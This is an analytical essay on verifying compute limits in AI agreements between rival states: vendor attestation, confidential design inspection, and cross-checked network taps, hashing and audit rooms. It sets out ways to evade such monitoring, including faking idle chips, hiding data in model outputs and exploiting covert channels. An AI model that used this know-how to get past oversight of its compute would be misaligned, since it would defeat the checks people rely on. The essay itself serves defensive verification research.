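The open agent depends on closed software. NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, in the agent's documentation, lists DCGM's proprietary package as a required component. *Install DCGM* describes this package as containing the functions missing from the open-source project, and treats it as recommended but optional for DCGM users. An auditor who compiled the agent from source would therefore still have to install a program whose code they could not read.

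Fleet Intelligence also supports more types of chip for monitoring than for attestation. The launch post lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and the compatibility check described in NVIDIA's *Usage* also accepts the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips. But the agent's attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips, and only when they are not in confidential mode. A Hopper chip can attest through NVIDIA's confidential-computing tools, but Fleet Intelligence will only monitor it.

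Suppose State B sends an inspector to a data centre in State A where every machine runs the agent on Blackwell chips. The inspector can read the agent's code and confirm that it contains no commands to change the GPUs. If the inspector also accepts NVIDIA's certificates, a passing result shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU was running firmware that NVIDIA had released, and it shows the GPU's debugging status. Because each GPU has a unique identity, the inspector can also count the GPUs that reported.

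The inspector could not rely on the utilisation figures, because they pass through a computer that State A controls and the attestation result doesn't cover them. State A could alter the agent, or the software beneath it, to make busy chips appear idle. It could also remove a machine from the service with a single command. NVIDIA built the service to help data-centre operators find faulty chips, and these weaknesses matter little for that purpose because an operator has no reason to deceive itself.

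The inspector also couldn't show that the GPU has no hidden functions. Gu and colleagues tried reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main block of control registers, the small memory cells that software uses to operate the chip. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA needs to leave some registers open so that data centres can manage the GPU, but without public specifications the researchers couldn't establish what each one did. They called on NVIDIA to explain them. The registers may all be harmless, but State A would have to trust NVIDIA on that.

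NVIDIA could fix some of these problems more easily than anyone else. For example, it could have the GPU sign its own utilisation readings, or build a protected meter into its next generation of GPUs. State B would then no longer depend on State A's computer, but both states would depend even more on NVIDIA.

### The vendor and its government

The main objection to proprietary mechanisms is that a foreign state has to trust the vendor and the vendor's government. NVIDIA controls the root certificate, the firmware signatures and the reference values. If the US government compelled NVIDIA to cooperate, the company could sign special firmware for selected machines and issue matching reference values, and every check in the attestation would pass. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has done this, but a rival state would have to allow for the possibility.

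Governments have misplaced this kind of trust before. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and had it sell machines with weakened encryption to many of its customers. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation in 2020, using the agencies' internal histories. The BND had left the operation more than 25 years earlier, but the CIA had continued until 2018.

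Crypto AG's customers could take their machines apart, but this did not protect them, because the designers aimed for weaknesses that standard statistical tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if found. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. The company sent an expert who blamed an older voice scrambler and said the main product was still secure, and Argentina kept buying. The Soviet Union and China, the states most like the rivals in an AI agreement, suspected the company's Western connections despite Switzerland's neutrality and never became customers.

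The comparison with NVIDIA is limited because NVIDIA is a listed company that outside researchers study closely, and nobody has shown that an intelligence agency owns it or has weakened its chips. But the US government already has legal authority over NVIDIA, so it would not need to own the company in secret. Crypto AG's customers risked having their messages read, whereas a state that relied on a rival's chips to verify an AI agreement could also receive false reports about what that rival was doing.

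### Export enforcement needs only one side's trust

Defenders of proprietary mechanisms can reply that the most immediate use of these mechanisms does not require a rival's trust. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know when smugglers have taken them to China. For that purpose, only the US government has to trust the device, and it can question NVIDIA, examine its designs and punish it for lying. Buyers only have to accept the device as a condition of getting the chip, even if they don't trust its reports.

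Checking a chip's location shows how this works. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has come from at most

(300,000 km/s × 0.010 s) ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away.

Network delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would need a device close to the server that could sign with the chip's key, so the location check depends on the key being impossible to copy. An exporting state that trusts the chipmaker can leave the protection of the key to that company.

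CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) that a central system of this kind, supplemented by physical inspections, would be the most robust and feasible option. The system would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, though CSET stresses that it has significant shortcomings. CSET would first let companies choose their own methods, and only later have the US export-control agency consider mandating one. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by the agency, rather than the chipmaker, run the servers. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

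An AI agreement would need much more than this. Critics cited by CSIS point out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because some data centres have no outside connection and large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once. It gives an export investigator a reason to send someone to look, but under an agreement that limits computation, it could hide part of a training run.

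The reply fails when the evidence has to convince a rival state. In export enforcement, the chipmaker and the verifier are on the same side, so the chipmaker's loyalty to its government makes the evidence more credible to that government. In a mutual agreement, the chipmaker may be on the side of the state being checked. If the US declared that a training run had stayed below 10^26 operations and NVIDIA's chips confirmed it, China would be relying on an American company for evidence about American developers. The US would have the same problem with a report from Huawei's chips in China, however much it trusted NVIDIA.

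NVIDIA chips inside China would reverse the problem. The US might accept their reports, but China would worry about spying and remote shutdown. CSIS notes that when Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chip, they cited claims by US experts that the chip could track its users' location or be disabled remotely. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any backdoors. An exporter can impose a device on reluctant buyers only while they prefer its chips to the alternatives. CSIS warns that built-in enforcement features could push customers towards suppliers they consider more neutral.

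Proprietary mechanisms therefore suit export controls, domestic regulation and agreements among states that already trust the vendor's government. For an agreement between rivals, the chipmaker would have to let the other side examine its firmware, circuits and handling of keys. It might agree to show these to a few government inspectors even if it refused to publish them.

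## The case for showing designs to governments without publishing them

Under confidential inspection, a chipmaker would let officials from each state in an agreement read its circuit designs, firmware source code and procedures for handling keys, provided they kept what they saw secret. Neither the public nor the company's competitors would see the design.

Software vendors have for years shown governments their source code without publishing it, in order to keep their customers. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) reports that companies including Cisco, IBM and SAP let Russian agencies review their source code to get their products approved for sale. One agency conducted 13 reviews between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the three years before the Reuters investigation. Reviewers often work in a "clean room", a secure facility where they can read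 the code but cannot copy or alter it. Cisco checks its code beforehand for flaws that a reviewer could exploit.

A security agency sees more of a design than a company would publish. The agency can use its secret knowledge of how other states attack hardware without revealing that knowledge, and it can warn its own side about a flaw before attackers learn of it.

Showing designs privately protects a chipmaker less well when the inspectors come from a rival state. Inspectors remember what they read, and NVIDIA would be showing its circuits to the government of China, where Huawei and other companies make competing AI chips. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to mutual inspection of advanced chip production. Trade secrets help keep NVIDIA and the manufacturer TSMC ahead, and their home governments would treat a leak as a major economic risk and perhaps a military one.

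### The Huawei centre at Banbury

The UK ran the best-documented inspection of this kind. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government, which saw possible risks in Huawei's role in national telephone networks. An Oversight Board has supervised the centre since 2014. In the years covered here, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

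The inspectors had unusually good access. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, Huawei's headquarters had approved the centre's building to hold all of the company's source code. Staff could test equipment on copies of the operators' networks. The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the security clearance that British intelligence officers hold, and Ernst & Young checked every year that headquarters was not interfering. In 2018 a team of 38 completed 39 product evaluations.

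They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues that year. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei had told its programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory, but in some places the code redefined a safe function's name so that it called an unsafe one, which made the code much harder to audit.

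The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. That conclusion is plausible, but a deliberate weakness would be hard to recognise in code this untidy because it would look like another mistake. A guarantee processor should be easier to inspect because it would be much smaller and simpler than a base station.

### Matching the code to the equipment

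Reading source code is useful only if the equipment runs that code. To check, HCSEC tried to compile the source itself and compare the result with the program Huawei shipped, a test it called binary equivalence. The first attempt, in 2011, failed. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020) explains that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei seems to have started sending the full code only in 2017.

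Even with all the source code, the inspectors struggled to reproduce Huawei's programs. The company's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could turn the same code into different programs. Huawei managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that version. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board still could not be confident that the code the inspectors had read was the code running in UK networks.

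HCSEC had verified eight product builds by the end of 2019, though each match took a special project. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again gives a figure of eight for 2020, and says Huawei promised builds of the same kind for every official release of its carrier products sold in the UK from December 2020. These results came eight years after the first attempt, even with a cooperative vendor and a government that could threaten its sales. Inspectors of an AI chip would also have to establish whether its circuits match the design they were shown, and they cannot recompile circuits to check.

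A match also covers only one version. In 2019 HCSEC had to examine five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators. Repairs also needed checking, because when Huawei patched a set of serious flaws that year, it added a command that switched off other protections.

The HCSEC Oversight Board offered only "limited" assurance, and said it could offer even that only because the inspectors understood the defects fairly well. It still regarded the discovery of those defects as a sign that the arrangement was working. That view is reasonable for a telephone network, because operators can add other defences around weak equipment, but a state that relies on a meter to detect cheating has fewer ways to compensate if the meter is weak.

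American sanctions, which neither the vendor nor the inspectors controlled, then undermined the arrangement. They delayed deliveries of testing tools to HCSEC and led Huawei to replace American components, so the inspectors had to start examining a new generation of hardware. After the US tightened its rules in 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying some products because it feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about them. That July the UK government announced that it would remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

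### Microsoft's Government Security Program

Microsoft's programme comes closer to an agreement between rivals, because several of them could read the same code. Microsoft launched it with NATO and a Russian organisation as signatories (Microsoft, 2003), and eWeek reported a month later that China had joined. By September 2004 there were about 30 participants, including China and Taiwan, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004).

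Microsoft gives governments narrower access than HCSEC has. Its *Government Security Program* describes a web portal where officials can read selected source code, and four Transparency Centers where they can analyse it more deeply. Participants now come from more than 40 countries and international organisations. Inspectors still have to establish whether the software they run was built from the source code they read, which Microsoft has acknowledged is an "unsettling question".

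A state can inspect a foreign product for years and still decide against it, as China did with Microsoft's. The company opened a Transparency Center in Beijing, but it told Bloomberg in 2025 that it had closed its Chinese facilities and that nobody had visited one since 2019 (Claims Journal, 2025). The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China* describes six Chinese government procurement guides published between December 2023 and May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth included only a special government edition of Windows, with extra conditions. This doesn't show that Chinese inspectors distrusted Microsoft's code, because China may simply prefer domestic suppliers.

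### Access, reporting and third states

Confidential inspection lets whoever controls a design choose who sees it. *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported that Microsoft had identified just over 60 eligible countries, based on their laws and attitudes on intellectual property, and had excluded states under a US embargo. A vendor can also withdraw access later, whereas it can't take back other people's copies of a published design. Symantec stopped cooperating with Russian reviews because it considered one of the testing laboratories too close to the Russian government, and Fortune (2017) reported that McAfee had ended its reviews too.

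Inspectors under a confidentiality agreement also depend on others for permission to report. Members of the Huawei board could not disclose confidential information without its owner's consent. Even so, the board published detailed and often damning annual reports, which all its members, including Huawei's, approved. A confidentiality agreement can therefore allow inspectors to publish their findings, but it stops outsiders from checking them. In 2016, for example, HCSEC described serious problems in how Huawei managed its code. Huawei rejected the findings, but later work by HCSEC and the NCSC confirmed them. If State B said that State A's meters undercounted and State A denied it, other governments would have to decide whom to believe. If the design were published, their own experts could repeat the test.

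Third states gain little from a private inspection. The Huawei board's remit excluded equipment outside the UK. The NCSC had no evidence that the British versions belonged to a global product line, so it could not use other countries' analysis. A foreign government that wanted to rely on the British results would face the same uncertainty. An AI agreement that began with two states would therefore need a new inspection for each state that joined. These inspections could be hard to staff, since HCSEC struggled to recruit even its 40 or so specialists. Publication would let a small state draw on several independent reviews, although it would still have to check that its own devices followed the published design.

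### When an inspector keeps a flaw

A state that inspects a design might find a flaw and exploit it instead of reporting it. Governments already have this opportunity with Microsoft's source code, which Microsoft says they can use to look for vulnerabilities. A flaw in AI governance hardware could help a state cheat, spy on its rival, or sabotage its rival's chips.

HCSEC normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. For flaws of national significance, the HCSEC Oversight Board let the centre delay giving Huawei the full details while the UK protected itself, as happened in 2019. The stated purpose was defensive, and the NCSC knew of no one having exploited that year's flaws in the UK. But during the delay, the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, knew more than Huawei did about a serious weakness in Huawei's products. *The 2019 Huawei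 cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, raises the possibility that the centre's real purpose was to find flaws for GCHQ. Its main evidence, the staff's high security clearance, is weak, but Huawei's other customers had no way to rule out that possibility.

American officials had similar suspicions about China and Russia. The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010) describes a leaked diplomatic cable that linked Topsec, a Chinese security firm with access to Windows source code, to a government body that recruited hackers. The cable did not identify an attack that depended on the code. Microsoft replied that governments reviewed its code in a managed and audited environment. None of the officials who spoke to Reuters about Russian reviews could name a hack that those reviews had made possible. This is somewhat reassuring,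 though a state that had exploited a review would try to hide it.

An agreement could require inspectors to report every flaw to all parties at once. Nobody could enforce this fully, because an audited reading room records which files an inspector opened but not what the inspector noticed.

Publication doesn't remove the problem either. An intelligence agency can study a public design and say nothing about what it finds. What changes is the chance that someone else will find the same flaw and report it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each outside team has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With one such team the chance is 10%, and with twenty it is

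1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

The benefit would be smaller, because reviewers trained in the same methods tend to miss the same things. Some who found a flaw would also keep quiet or tell only their own government. According to Claims Journal, a 2021 Chinese law requires companies and researchers who find a vulnerability to report it to a government ministry within 48 hours. If a Chinese researcher found a flaw in a published design, the Chinese government might hear of it before other states could fix it.

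Still, a state that keeps a flaw in a public design secret can't count on being able to exploit it for long, so the flaw is a poor basis for cheating on an agreement meant to last for years. Open development could also bring more adversarial testing than even the great powers could easily match, according to Harack and colleagues. This argument is strongest for firmware and digital logic, which many people can test on ordinary computers. Far fewer teams have the laboratory equipment to attack a secure enclosure, so a state that found a way through one could expect to keep that method secret for longer, even if the design were public.

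## The case for checking each other's devices instead of sharing one

Both states rely on the same device whether a chipmaker publishes its design or shows it only to officials. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working draft by Naci Cankaya, argues that researchers should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states both trust. Instead, each state would use processors that it alone trusts and check everything the other side's processors send out. The only parts both would have to trust are simple ones that contain no logic and that both can inspect, such as glass fibre and enclosures.

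### Why give up on a shared processor

Cankaya argues that nobody can prove a chip contains no hardware Trojan, because an inspection can miss one. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides can trust and, by his account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore proposes that each state distrust any processor it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

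His second premise is that states should be able to deploy the system within weeks or months, on chips they already own and with parts that suppliers already sell. This counts heavily against new AI chips, which take years to develop, but less against the simple shared devices that Harack and colleagues prefer. He also expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

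The third premise is that the system doesn't have to be perfect. Cankaya borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A state that cheats on an agreement usually wants to stay in it and avoid the consequences, so it has to remain hidden. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If getting caught would cost a state ten times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. The cheater also has to escape every time. With a 5% chance of detection at each attempt, a state that made 50 independent attempts would face a

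1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

chance of getting caught at least once. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, sets the same goal for verification, which is to make the expected return from cheating negative.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a method that worked once would probably work again. Cankaya accepts that a state could rehearse on a copy of the equipment, but points out that the state would still have to get past every layer of defence at the same time. A bigger problem is that a government might accept a substantial risk of discovery if it believed that a secret AI project would give it a decisive military lead.

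Deterrence also depends on knowing why a check failed. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. A state that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear from being caught, but a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants engineers to measure the usual rate of false alarms in advance, and he wants the two states to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, whose content he leaves to negotiators.

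### From the cable to the audit

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya wrote with four co-authors, describes the main piece of equipment. It is a gateway, a kind of network tap through which all traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world must pass. Combined with the audit in Cankaya's draft, it would work as follows if State A owned the data centre and State B were checking it:

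1. Traffic reaches the gateway in readable form, because the data centre has already removed the encryption that protected it on the internet. If State A also encrypts traffic internally, it must store the keys for later.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry one.
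3. State B's processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
4. The hashes leave on a separate optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives State A an identical copy, and State A computes the same hashes itself to confirm that nothing else is going out.
5. State B stores the hashes. State A keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
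6. Later, State B picks hashes at random and asks State A for the data behind them. State A feeds this data into a sealed audit room inside its own data centre.
7. Computers belonging to each side repeat the work and compare their conclusions. If they agree, the room releases a short result in a format the states have already approved.

State B's processor therefore handles State A's readable data, including customers' conversations. State A can tolerate this only because it sees every bit that the processor sends to State B. The simplest splitters are two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light passes into each branch. They have no software or circuits, and an inspector can examine them under a microscope. Cankaya proposes making them easy to swap, so that either state could send one to a laboratory at short notice.

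A copy of the bits might not capture a signal in the light itself, such as a slight change in wavelength. State A would therefore pass the outgoing hashes through its own equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then back into new light. State A might alter the hashes in the process, so a second splitter sends the new signal back to State B's processor, which compares it with what it sent.

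The warden needs random numbers to overwrite header fields, and whichever side chose them could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore use a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If State A commits to 1011 and State B to 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot predict or steer the result. Both sides can then watch the outgoing traffic to confirm that the warden used the agreed numbers.

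Cankaya recommends equipping the audit room with at least three sets of computers with different hardware, software and suppliers. State A would trust one, State B another, and a third party the last. All would receive the same inputs, and nothing would leave the room unless their outputs matched. Missing data, or data that didn't match its hash, would count as an outright failure by State A. If the computers disagreed, or the repeated calculation gave a different answer, the states would investigate. They would also have to limit how often State B's computer could fail, because a deliberate fault can convey one bit of information.

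This seems to require State B to own AI chips it fully trusts. Cankaya avoids that by splitting the job between a small trusted computer and ordinary AI chips. The small computer gives the AI chips the inputs but not State A's claimed output, then compares their output with that claim itself. A compromised AI chip could not simply return the expected answer, because it would not have been given it.

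Repeating the work exactly is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. State A would have to record its chip type, model weights, software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya says only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment when a model is answering users.

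He also considers replacing the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let State A prove a result without revealing the data behind it. State B's computers would then never handle the data, but the proofs are still slow. One system he cites took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters.

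### How much traffic the gateway would carry

For a data centre with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token leaves in its own message of 200 bytes. The outgoing traffic would be

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × 8 = 3.2 × 10^11 bits per second,

or 320 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Packet headers, at roughly 50 bytes per message, would bring the total to about 400 Gb/s, though the gateway hashes only the contents. Twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 Gb/s while taking up some 13% of a programmable chip that costs $4,000 or less.

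State A would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data a year, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. The drives would cost about €22.5 million in total, which the paper puts at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. State B would need about 200 petabytes if it stored a separate hash for every message, and far less if each hash covered many messages. Hashing many messages together also protects State A, because State B might be able to guess a very short message by hashing likely candidates until one matched.

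These figures are deliberately high for traffic from a chatbot service. They assume that every GPU is fully busy answering outside customers, and they don't count the savings if a company sends many tokens in each message or compresses its records. But a data centre also sends files and management traffic, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question. His cost estimate holds only if total traffic is no more than 100 times the chatbot traffic. At that limit, storing everything for a year without compression would require €2.25 billion worth of hard drives, a serious expense even for a data centre of this size.

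State B would recompute only a small part of the record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and State B checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 0.1% of the records are false and the states check 3,000 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is. This assumes that a check always exposes a false record. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 0.1% of the work is about 100 GPUs running full time, so the states would have to decide how much hidden work they could tolerate before choosing a sample size.

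Training is harder to monitor than a chatbot service because the chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another, and none of it has to leave the data centre. State B could monitor a single boundary around the whole training cluster or tap its internal network, where Cankaya expects that sampling would be necessary. With either method, State B would have to infer the number of operations from recorded traffic and recomputed samples, rather than count them directly, to check compliance with a limit of 10^26. Cankaya prefers detailed evidence because he thinks a total count reveals too little about what a model is for or how its owner uses it.

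### What the taps cannot settle

Like attestation, the gateway can't reveal an undeclared data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves that problem out.

The gateway makes it hard to export the results of secret work from a declared data centre, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. This matters most when a long calculation has a small but valuable result. To catch such a calculation, State B would need other evidence of how busy the chips were, such as data from internal taps or a comparison of the declared work with the cluster's capacity.

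State A could also hide information in ordinary model outputs, because small differences between runs are hard to tell from deliberate ones. The paper estimates a worst case of about 40 megabits a second for 200,000 fully used GPUs, far more than any other remaining leak through the gateway. Its main remedy is to recompute outputs exactly, which would leave State A no unexplained differences to exploit. This looks achievable for answering users, because recent systems can often repeat their calculations exactly under fixed conditions, but nobody has shown it working in a complete verification system.

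All of this assumes that data can leave only through the gateway, so Cankaya would have guards, cameras and sensors monitor who enters the building, what they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. The sensors could send State B an alarm but no other data. He thinks shielding and electronic noise could keep leaks from the servers below a few kilobits a second, which is far easier than stopping them completely. The audit room needs stricter protection because State B's own programmable computers would handle State A's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might contain only three racks of equipment, which makes it more practical to guard closely.

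This approach needs a lot of physical security, which weakens the claim that it avoids the problem of trust. Both states would still have to agree on who installs the taps, where the audit room gets its power, and which guards may enter. Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. These problems are familiar to inspectors and probably easier than proving that a complex chip has no Trojan, but someone would have to solve them at every monitored data centre.

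### When rival blocs each supply a part

Aarne and Petrie apply a similar idea to hardware attached to AI chips. Two rival blocs would each design and manufacture a security processor to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock down. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device as long as they believed the two blocs were not conspiring. The arrangement works best with only two blocs, because every additional one would want its own processor.

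Even with duplicate processors, the two sides still have to share a component that compares the outputs, and a casing has to protect it. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. They expect duplication to raise costs somewhat, and give an increase from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost as an illustration of what they consider bearable. They leave the engineering of the paired processors for later work.

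Another proposal is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips. If Bloc A builds the enclosures for Bloc B's chips, it has good reason to make them hard to break into, because Bloc B is the one that might try. Bloc B could reduce the risk from any backdoor Bloc A had built in by keeping Bloc A away from the chips once they were in use.

Aarne and Petrie would not extend this exchange to the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in a part such as the licence mechanism might let Bloc A restrict Bloc B's chips in unexpected ways. Paired processors carry a related risk, since if a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

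Cankaya's design reduces this danger. State B's hash processor works on a copy of the traffic, so a wrong hash leads to an investigation while the AI chips keep running. The active warden is an exception because it receives and retransmits live traffic, so its failure could cut the data centre off from its customers.

### What still has to be open

With cross-checking, the rules the processors follow need to be open, rather than the processors themselves. State A can't confirm a hash unless it knows exactly which data State B's processor included and how it grouped the packets, so the gateway's specification would be fully open source. The two states would also have to agree in advance on what to hash. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* shows that a device could hash an entire packet, leave out some headers, hash only the contents, or first reassemble the contents of several packets.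 Two untampered devices that used different methods would produce different hashes and cause a false alarm.

| Part | Who relies on it | What both states need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | The parts themselves, with samples available for laboratory tests |
| Hashing rules, packet groups and coin-flip protocol | Both | The complete specification |
| State B's hash processor | State B | Everything it sends out |
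| Audit computers | Each state relies on its own | The inputs and the final outputs |
| Cabling, enclosures and sensors | Both | The installed equipment and how it behaves |

The third and fourth rows show the main difference from flexHEG. State B could use a secret processor from its own defence industry, and NVIDIA would not have to show its circuits to China. Publishing these processors' designs might add some reassurance, but the system doesn't depend on it.

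The arguments for publishing a complete chip design, rather than showing it in confidence, also apply to this shared specification, and Cankaya counts on open attempts to break the system before any state installs it. But a state without its own chip industry could not easily build the processors that Cankaya says it should trust, even with a public specification. It would have to rely on an ally's equipment, which is a serious drawback for an agreement with many members.

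### Prototypes in 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presents the gateway as a concept that still needs testing, but its components are already used in other industries. Passive splitters are common in telecommunications, and Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of programmable network taps to record trading traffic. Financial regulators also deal with traders who try to hide what they are doing, but those traders don't control the exchange's building, whereas State A would control its data centre.

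Two companies are now building parts of such a system, and Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, wrote it after leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support such tools. The firm is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, which checks a model's output despite small numerical differences between runs. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes both positive and negative results. That independence should make Lucid's results more useful to a suspicious state than a demonstration the developer controls.

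Most of the engineering that this approach needs has not started or is not on track. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a tap that hashes packets, Amodo graded 17 areas of work in its own status report. Four were active, six had not started, seven were not on track, and one, memory wipes, was uncertain. These figures add up to 18, so the summary may count one area twice. *Fides* identifies 11 areas where developers could make some progress with software alone.

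A memory wipe would help counter secret work inside a declared data centre, because State A would have to erase any data it had kept there. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how State B could check this without trusting State A's machines. State B sends a starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough further numbers to fill its memory. State B then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations, with a time limit too short for the machine to recalculate them. A machine that still held other data would lack room for all the numbers, so it would eventually fail a check.

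Amodo first calculated that just filling 130 gibibytes of memory would take about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made this much faster. Amodo estimates 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system, not counting disks, based on speeds measured on its own hardware. It corrected an earlier estimate that left out part of the security requirement.

Disks are still the main obstacle to wiping a machine. Amodo's test drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 mebibytes a second over a full terabyte. At that speed, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours to wipe. All connected machines also have to be wiped at the same time, since data could otherwise move from one to another. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches, and some memory on each machine has to hold the wiping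 software. Amodo hopes to reduce the unwiped portion to less than one gibibyte.

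## Whether a published design can be matched to the finished chip

An auditor who has read a complete design knows what the chip is supposed to do. But the two states would rely on finished chips, which leave the factory months later, after several companies and a great deal of software have converted the design into other forms. Someone could alter the design at any of these steps.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, scores the threat of a hardware Trojan from 0 to 10. The score is 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines the design with bought-in components) all conspire. It falls to 8 if the manufacturer is not involved and to 6 if the designer is not involved. The designer's absence lowers the score more because a designer knows the circuit well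 enough to hide a Trojan behind a very rare trigger. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but they support publishing the design so that outsiders can read the designer's work. Publication does much less to protect against a dishonest manufacturer.

### From source code to layout

A designer could hide a function in the RTL itself. Reviewers can look for it by reading and simulating the code and by proving particular properties, such as that no instruction can lower the meter's count.

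Synthesis software then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A compromised synthesis program could add or change gates. The usual safeguard is a formal equivalence check, in which a separate program proves that the RTL and the netlist give the same outputs for every possible input. Engineers already run such checks to catch software errors. However, a Trojan in the original RTL would pass, because the netlist would contain it too. The proof also covers only the circuit's logic, so it can miss secrets leaking through the chip's power use or timing.

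Other software turns the netlist into a layout, the drawing that the factory will print. It builds the layout mostly from standard cells, which are ready-made drawings of small circuits. Another program then checks the layout by working out the gates from the drawn shapes and comparing them with the netlist.

Outsiders could also repeat the whole process and see whether they get an identical layout. Programmers call this a reproducible build. They would need the same tools, settings and cell library, and HCSEC's years of trouble with Huawei's code show how hard this can be even for software. If the design software is compromised, however, everyone who uses it will reproduce the same Trojan. A second program from another maker would produce a different layout, but auditors could check both layouts against the RTL.

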